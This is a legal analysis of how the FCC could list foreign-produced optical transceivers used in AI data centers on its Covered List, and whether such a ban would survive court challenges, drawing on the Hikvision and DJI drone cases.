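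The FCC would then publish a notice adding the transceivers to the list, probably on the next business day. If the determination arrived on Monday 14 December, for example, the ban could take effect on Tuesday 15 December, even if the notice had not yet been published in the Federal Register.

The FCC could not easily use the open rulemaking instead. An agency normally has to give the public notice of the kind of rule it means to adopt, and the FCC raised transceivers in FCC 26-50 only as a component that companies might have to disclose. To base an import ban on that document, the FCC would probably have to issue a new proposal and take another round of comments.

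After a listing, suppliers could apply for Conditional Approvals if the entry allowed them. Arnold & Porter notes that any party can also ask the FCC to waive its rules for good cause. If the FCC later proposed to stop imports of models it had already authorized, it would have to consider public comments for the first time in the process.

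## Whether a ban would survive in court

Companies shut out by a ban could also sue. No court has decided whether the FCC may list a whole category of foreign-produced goods, so any forecast has to rely on cases about other parts of the system. Judges would probably defer to officials on whether Chinese transceivers are dangerous. They would examine more closely whether the Secure Networks Act covers these modules and lets the FCC list every foreign producer at once. It could take years for a challenger to get a court to consider those questions.

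### Whether the Act covers a data center module

Under section 1608, the FCC can list equipment only if it is "essential to the provision of advanced communications service." Congress took its definition of that service from an older one for broadband, which describes a high-speed, switched capability that lets users send and receive high-quality voice, data, graphics and video.

Most optical modules in an AI data center link the operator's own machines to one another. Nobody outside the company subscribes to that network, and no household would lose its internet connection if it stopped. A challenger would start by arguing that the operator is therefore not providing a communications service to anyone, so a module that only carries data between AI chips cannot be essential to such a service.

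The government's best answer is that the Act covers equipment by type, regardless of where a buyer installs it. Internet providers also use optical transceivers, and a fiber network cannot work without them. If that makes transceivers essential, the FCC can list them as a type, and a cloud company could not avoid the ban by promising to use its modules for something else. Congress also knew how to limit a restriction by use, because it restricted Chinese surveillance cameras only for certain purposes, but it put no such limit in Section 1608.

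This answer is strong for transceivers in general, but a narrower ban would weaken it. Manufacturers are developing 3.2-terabit modules mainly for AI clusters. A ban starting at that speed would disrupt the industry least, but it would give challengers their strongest version of this argument, because it might at first cover only modules that no broadband provider uses. The government could reply that cloud companies' networks also deliver video and other data to the public, and that fast modules spread to ordinary networks as prices fall.

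The FCC's own, broader definition helps the government because it covers equipment "used in" such a network. Showing that a network uses a module is much easier than showing that the module is essential. But the network must still provide the service, so the definition leaves open whether a module sold only for private clusters is covered. The FCC also cannot widen the law through its own regulations.

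Until 2024, judges generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, under a doctrine named after the 1984 case *Chevron*. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which requires judges to decide for themselves what a law means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has kept to it since.

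The timing of the FCC's definition helps it, since the agency adopted it in the same year that the Act became law. But the definition replaces Congress's word "essential" with the looser "used in", and judges reading the Act for themselves would probably count that against it. The deadline for a direct challenge to the definition passed years ago, though courts usually let a company contest an old rule when an agency applies it to that company.

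### What the Hikvision ruling settled

Two Chinese-owned camera makers, Hikvision and Dahua, have already made a similar argument to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. They said surveillance cameras did not belong on the Covered List because they are not essential to broadband. The judges appeared skeptical at the December 2023 hearing. "We can't write an opinion that says we think Congress was just kidding," Judge Florence Pan said, according to Communications Litigation Today's *D.C. Circuit Judges Appear Skeptical of Chinese Video Surveillance Manufacturers* (2023).

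In *Hikvision USA v. FCC*, issued on 2 April 2024 and written by Pan, the court held that the companies could no longer use the earlier law to challenge their place on the FCC's list. In the Secure Equipment Act of 2021, Congress had ordered the FCC to stop authorizing equipment on the list, which already included the companies' cameras. Congress thereby ratified the list's contents, according to the summary in Justia's *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. FCC* (2024). The court did not decide whether cameras are essential to broadband.

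That reasoning would not protect a transceiver listing, because Congress could ratify only the entries that existed in 2021 and has passed no law on transceivers since. A transceiver case could therefore be the first to decide what "essential" means.

The ruling could still help the government somewhat. Congress saw cameras on the list and kept them there, so it cannot have had a very narrow idea of communications equipment, and a transceiver is much closer to the core of a broadband network than a camera is. But cameras may be a special case, because they reached the list through an earlier finding in which Congress itself named them.

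The camera makers won on a different point, the definition of "critical infrastructure". Congress had restricted their equipment for certain uses, including the surveillance of critical infrastructure, and the FCC defined that term to include anything connected to any of 16 sectors of the economy, some as broad as food and agriculture. The court found the definition "overly broad" and sent it back to the FCC, according to the law firm Taft's *DC Circuit Demands Clearer Definition of “Critical Infrastructure”*. The challengers' cameras stayed on the list, so Taft overstated their win when it concluded that the bottom line favored them. The title of the law firm Cooley's *Court Instructs FCC to Amend Definition of ‘Critical Infrastructure’* (2024) describes the result more accurately.

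Judges might treat a transceiver case the same way, accepting the security finding but requiring the FCC to justify anything it added. If a determination covered only the modules, and the bureau refused to authorize new switches with those modules installed, the switch maker would have a good argument that the FCC had exceeded the finding. In September, INCOMPAS asked the FCC to accept a similar limit, arguing that the meaning of "produced by" should stay closely tied to the underlying determination.

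### Listing every foreign producer at once

Section 1601(b) allows the FCC to list equipment "produced or provided by any entity" if there is a determination that the equipment "produced or provided by such entity" poses an unacceptable risk. The dispute over category bans is largely about the meaning of "such entity".

A challenger would argue that these words require officials to identify a producer and judge its equipment. The Act also calls for a "specific" determination. A finding about all foreign-made transceivers would cover factories that no official had examined, including some in allied countries. DJI has raised this objection to the drone listing. It wrote in its petition to the FCC that "for the first time" the bureau had added an "entire category of products", not particular companies' products, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *DJI vs the FCC* (2026).

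The government can answer that "any entity" ordinarily means every entity. If officials find that transceivers from all foreign factories are a risk, the finding is true of each producer, and it can be specific about the product and the danger without naming any producer. The Act also accepts Commerce Department determinations under Executive Order 13873, which expressly allows Commerce to treat particular technologies as prohibited categories. It would be odd if Congress had accepted category findings from Commerce but not from an interagency body.

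Both readings are plausible, but the challenger's fits the words "such entity" more naturally. The FCC's practice also helps the challenger, since the agency listed only named companies' products and services until December 2025. After *Loper Bright*, a reading that an agency adopted five years after the law passed will carry less weight than one it held from the start. In March 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation urged the FCC to reject DJI's and Autel's challenges to the drone listing, but even it described the Act in terms of companies, writing of the capabilities that "qualify an entity" for the list.

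This is probably the best argument against a ban on all foreign-produced transceivers. It would be no use against a determination that named Innolight and Eoptolink. It would have some force against a ban on modules made in China, but less, because officials could argue that Chinese law can compel every producer there to help the state. The drone determination used similar reasoning, referring to "the nature of legal regimes in certain foreign countries". That reasoning would not work for a factory in Japan, where officials would have to rely on the danger of depending on foreign supply.

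Some of the FCC's allies also think it is near the limit of its powers. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China published *Stranger Pings*, a report on Chinese telecommunications companies in American infrastructure. According to Law360, the report described the FCC's recent rulemakings as exploring "the outer limits of its authority" and said that "a significant legislative gap" remained.

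Challengers would quote that line, but it would not help them much. The committee was writing about telecommunications companies and the FCC's rulemakings, whereas the bureau lists products without a rulemaking. Courts also give little weight to what members of a later Congress think an earlier law means. The same committee has urged the FCC to "move forward" on transceivers. Its point about legislation helps the government more than it helps challengers, since Congress could remove most of the legal doubt by ordering the listing itself.

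### Process and evidence

A category listing applies to every present and future producer, which makes it look like an ordinary rule. Challengers could therefore argue that the FCC should have sought public comment before adopting it.

In the drone case, the FCC's *Respondents' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that the agency had no choice once the determination arrived. On that view, comments could not have changed the result. The government could add that the law exempts military and foreign affairs functions from the comment requirement. The no-choice argument works well when the bureau copies a definition from the determination, but less well when the bureau makes its own choices, such as later explaining which products a vague definition covers.

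Challengers may also struggle to find an agency that has to defend the determination. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal decisions, applies only to agencies. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency under that law, and the D.C. Circuit held in 1996 that the National Security Council is not an agency under the public-records law. A body convened by the White House might be out of reach for similar reasons, and the FCC would argue that it had only passed the finding on. Judges might respond by examining more closely whether the determination met its statutory conditions. If DoW made the determination alone, a challenger could more easily contest it directly, because DoW is plainly an agency.

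DJI complains that no one examined its products. In its *Petitioners’ Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the company says it wrote to five senior officials in March 2025 to welcome an investigation and never received a reply. It adds that the drone determination did not mention DJI. The determination does not name the company, but the passages the FCC quotes refer to the companies in section 1709 of the 2025 defense act, which include DJI.

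A recent ruling in DJI's separate lawsuit over its place on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list shows how judges may treat thin public evidence. On 14 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's view that DJI contributes to China's defense industry (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). It ruled that the lower court had erred by upholding that view on the unclassified record alone. DJI will stay on the list while a judge examines classified evidence, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*. The decision does not affect the FCC's drone listing (McNabb, 2026).

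A court could therefore uphold a transceiver ban even if the public determination were short, because the government could show judges secret evidence. But the government would need to have a reason on record, and the ruling suggests that judges will not supply one for it.

Courts still defer to officials' predictions about national security after *Loper Bright*. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Court accepted the government's forecast of what China might do with Americans' data without requiring proof that China had already done it. Judge Duncan's 2021 opinion in *Huawei Tech USA v. FCC* upheld an FCC rule against spending federal subsidies on equipment from companies it considered security risks. That opinion relied partly on *Chevron*, so its reading of the FCC's powers carries less weight now,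 but courts still typically defer to security judgments as it did. *DJI takes FCC to court* (2026), from the trade site DroneXL, rated DJI's legal odds as "not great" because of this deference, even though it found the company's procedural argument strong.

A claim that Chinese transceivers are harmless would therefore probably fail, even though no incident has been documented. An American company would have a better chance arguing that officials had given no reason for including its factory in Thailand, because judges could require the government to explain its decision without having to disagree with anyone about China.

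DJI's *Petition for Review* (2026) also invokes the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking property without a fair procedure. DJI's best precedent is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), in which the D.C. Circuit held that officials should have shown Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, the unclassified evidence before the president ordered it to give up its wind farm projects. The government would reply that Ralls already owned the projects, whereas nobody has a property right to FCC approval for a future product.

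The Fifth Amendment argument is even weaker against a category ban, because the Constitution does not usually entitle everyone affected by a general rule to a hearing. Naming Innolight instead would answer the objection about "such entity" but strengthen the company's claim to a hearing.

### Why challengers must go to the FCC first

The biggest practical obstacle to a court challenge is that FCC staff, not the commissioners, make the listing. Under the Communications Act, a company must apply for review by the full commission before it can take a staff decision to court. Goel and colleagues note that FCC rules also generally bar companies from raising arguments before the commissioners that staff had no chance to consider. Since staff take no comments before a listing, almost every argument is new. A cautious company might therefore have to ask staff to reconsider, then apply to the commissioners,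 and only then sue.

DJI tried to move faster by petitioning the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 20 February 2026, while its 21 January request for the FCC to reconsider the drone listing was still pending. On 6 March, the FCC asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the pending request meant the listing was not yet final, and that the commissioners had not reviewed the staff's decision. It also opposed putting the case on hold, arguing that a petition filed too early can never become valid.

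DJI replied that the ban was a final decision because it took effect on the day of the notice. It put its potential losses for 2026 at more than $1.5 billion. About $700 million of that came from 14 existing products whose approvals the FCC had set aside after the listing, using a power over approvals less than 30 days old. A transceiver with an SDoC has no such approval for the FCC to set aside. DJI also argued that the statute requires it to file for review but not to wait for an answer, because otherwise the FCC could block a lawsuit forever by never deciding.

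DJI also tried to use the FCC's argument against it. The Secure Networks Act says that "the Commission" shall place equipment on the list, so DJI argued that the bureau cannot ban a product if it does not count as the Commission when a company wants to sue. The FCC has a reasonable answer, because the Communications Act gives staff decisions the same force as the commissioners' own but sets a separate condition for going to court.

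DJI argues that the Constitution requires anyone with such sweeping and unreviewable power to be a properly appointed officer of the United States, and that there is no record of the full commission approving the bureau chief's appointment. If judges agreed, every listing the bureau has made could be open to question, as could a future one for transceivers. The commissioners could probably protect a listing by voting for it themselves.

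The latest appeals court decision on this requirement favors the FCC. In *Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026), pay-television companies challenged an FCC Media Bureau order involving the merger of two broadcasters, Nexstar and Tegna. On 9 July 2026 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case as premature because the commissioners had not yet ruled on the companies' application for review. The court also refused to order the FCC to rule sooner, noting that the law sets no deadline, that only three months had passed, and that the agency expected to act by the end of the year.

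A transceiver company could distinguish that case in part. The judges relied on the fact that a California court had already protected the companies from much of the harm, and an importer would have no such protection. They also left open a later request if circumstances changed, and their order is unpublished, so it carries less weight in future cases. But it would be hard to argue against the court's main point, that a company must wait for the commissioners' decision.

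The Ninth Circuit does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit, and its decision matters more for transceivers. A company can sue in the circuit where it has its principal office or in the D.C. Circuit, and Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the Ninth Circuit. If the Ninth Circuit accepted DJI's reading, a cloud company could sue there soon after applying for review.

If the FCC's reading prevailed, the delay could outlast the products at issue. China Unicom, a telecommunications company, asked the FCC to reconsider its listing in October 2022, and the FCC refused in May 2025. The document number shows that staff made that decision too, so the company would still have had to apply to the commissioners. If the FCC listed transceivers on 15 December 2026 and a company asked it to reconsider 30 days later, the same delay would push the answer to August 2029, after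 manufacturers expect to be producing 3.2-terabit modules in volume. The ban would stay in force in the meantime unless a court paused it, and the D.C. Circuit requires proof of severe and certain harm.

### Where the challenges stand

No ruling on the FCC's motion to dismiss DJI's case had been reported by early December 2026. In June the FCC invited comments by 28 August on a security assessment that DJI had submitted, according to the FCC's *Opportunity for Comment on Ex Parte Filing by SZ DJI Technology Co* (2026). DJI had asked the Ninth Circuit to wait until November, and warned that it might then proceed with the case if the FCC had still not decided.

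Autel, the other drone maker that Congress singled out, took its challenge only to the full commission, according to Wiley Rein's *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup*. That avoids the FCC's objection but lets the commissioners control the timing.

| Challenger | Target | Forum | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI | Drone listing | Ninth Circuit | FCC's motion to dismiss, March 2026; DJI's reply, April |
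| DJI | Drone listing | FCC | Comments on DJI's security assessment, due 28 August 2026 |
| Autel | Drone listing | Full commission | FCC set a comment schedule, March 2026 |
| Hikvision | FCC's October 2025 equipment rules | D.C. Circuit | Still pending in June 2026 |
| DJI | Pentagon's Section 1260H list | D.C. Circuit | Returned to the lower court, 14 August 2026 |

In its new case, Hikvision is challenging the October 2025 order that created the procedure for stopping imports of already approved models. The case was pending when the FCC used that procedure in June (FCC, 2026). It does not concern a category listing, but if the court struck the procedure down, the FCC would find it harder to extend a transceiver ban to modules already on the market.

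The DJI case may not settle whether the FCC may ban every foreign drone, which is the question that matters most for transceivers. DJI's equipment also falls under the separate law that Congress passed in 2024, so judges could uphold that part of the listing on that basis alone. A challenge from a maker of routers, inverters or robots would provide a clearer test, because Congress never ordered the FCC to list those products.

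American companies with factories abroad would have the best legal arguments against a ban on all foreign-produced modules, but they would also have the best chance of an exemption, which gives them a reason not to sue. Many router makers already have Conditional Approvals, and a company with an approval has little to gain from a long case against the government that granted it. Transceiver makers could end up in the same position.
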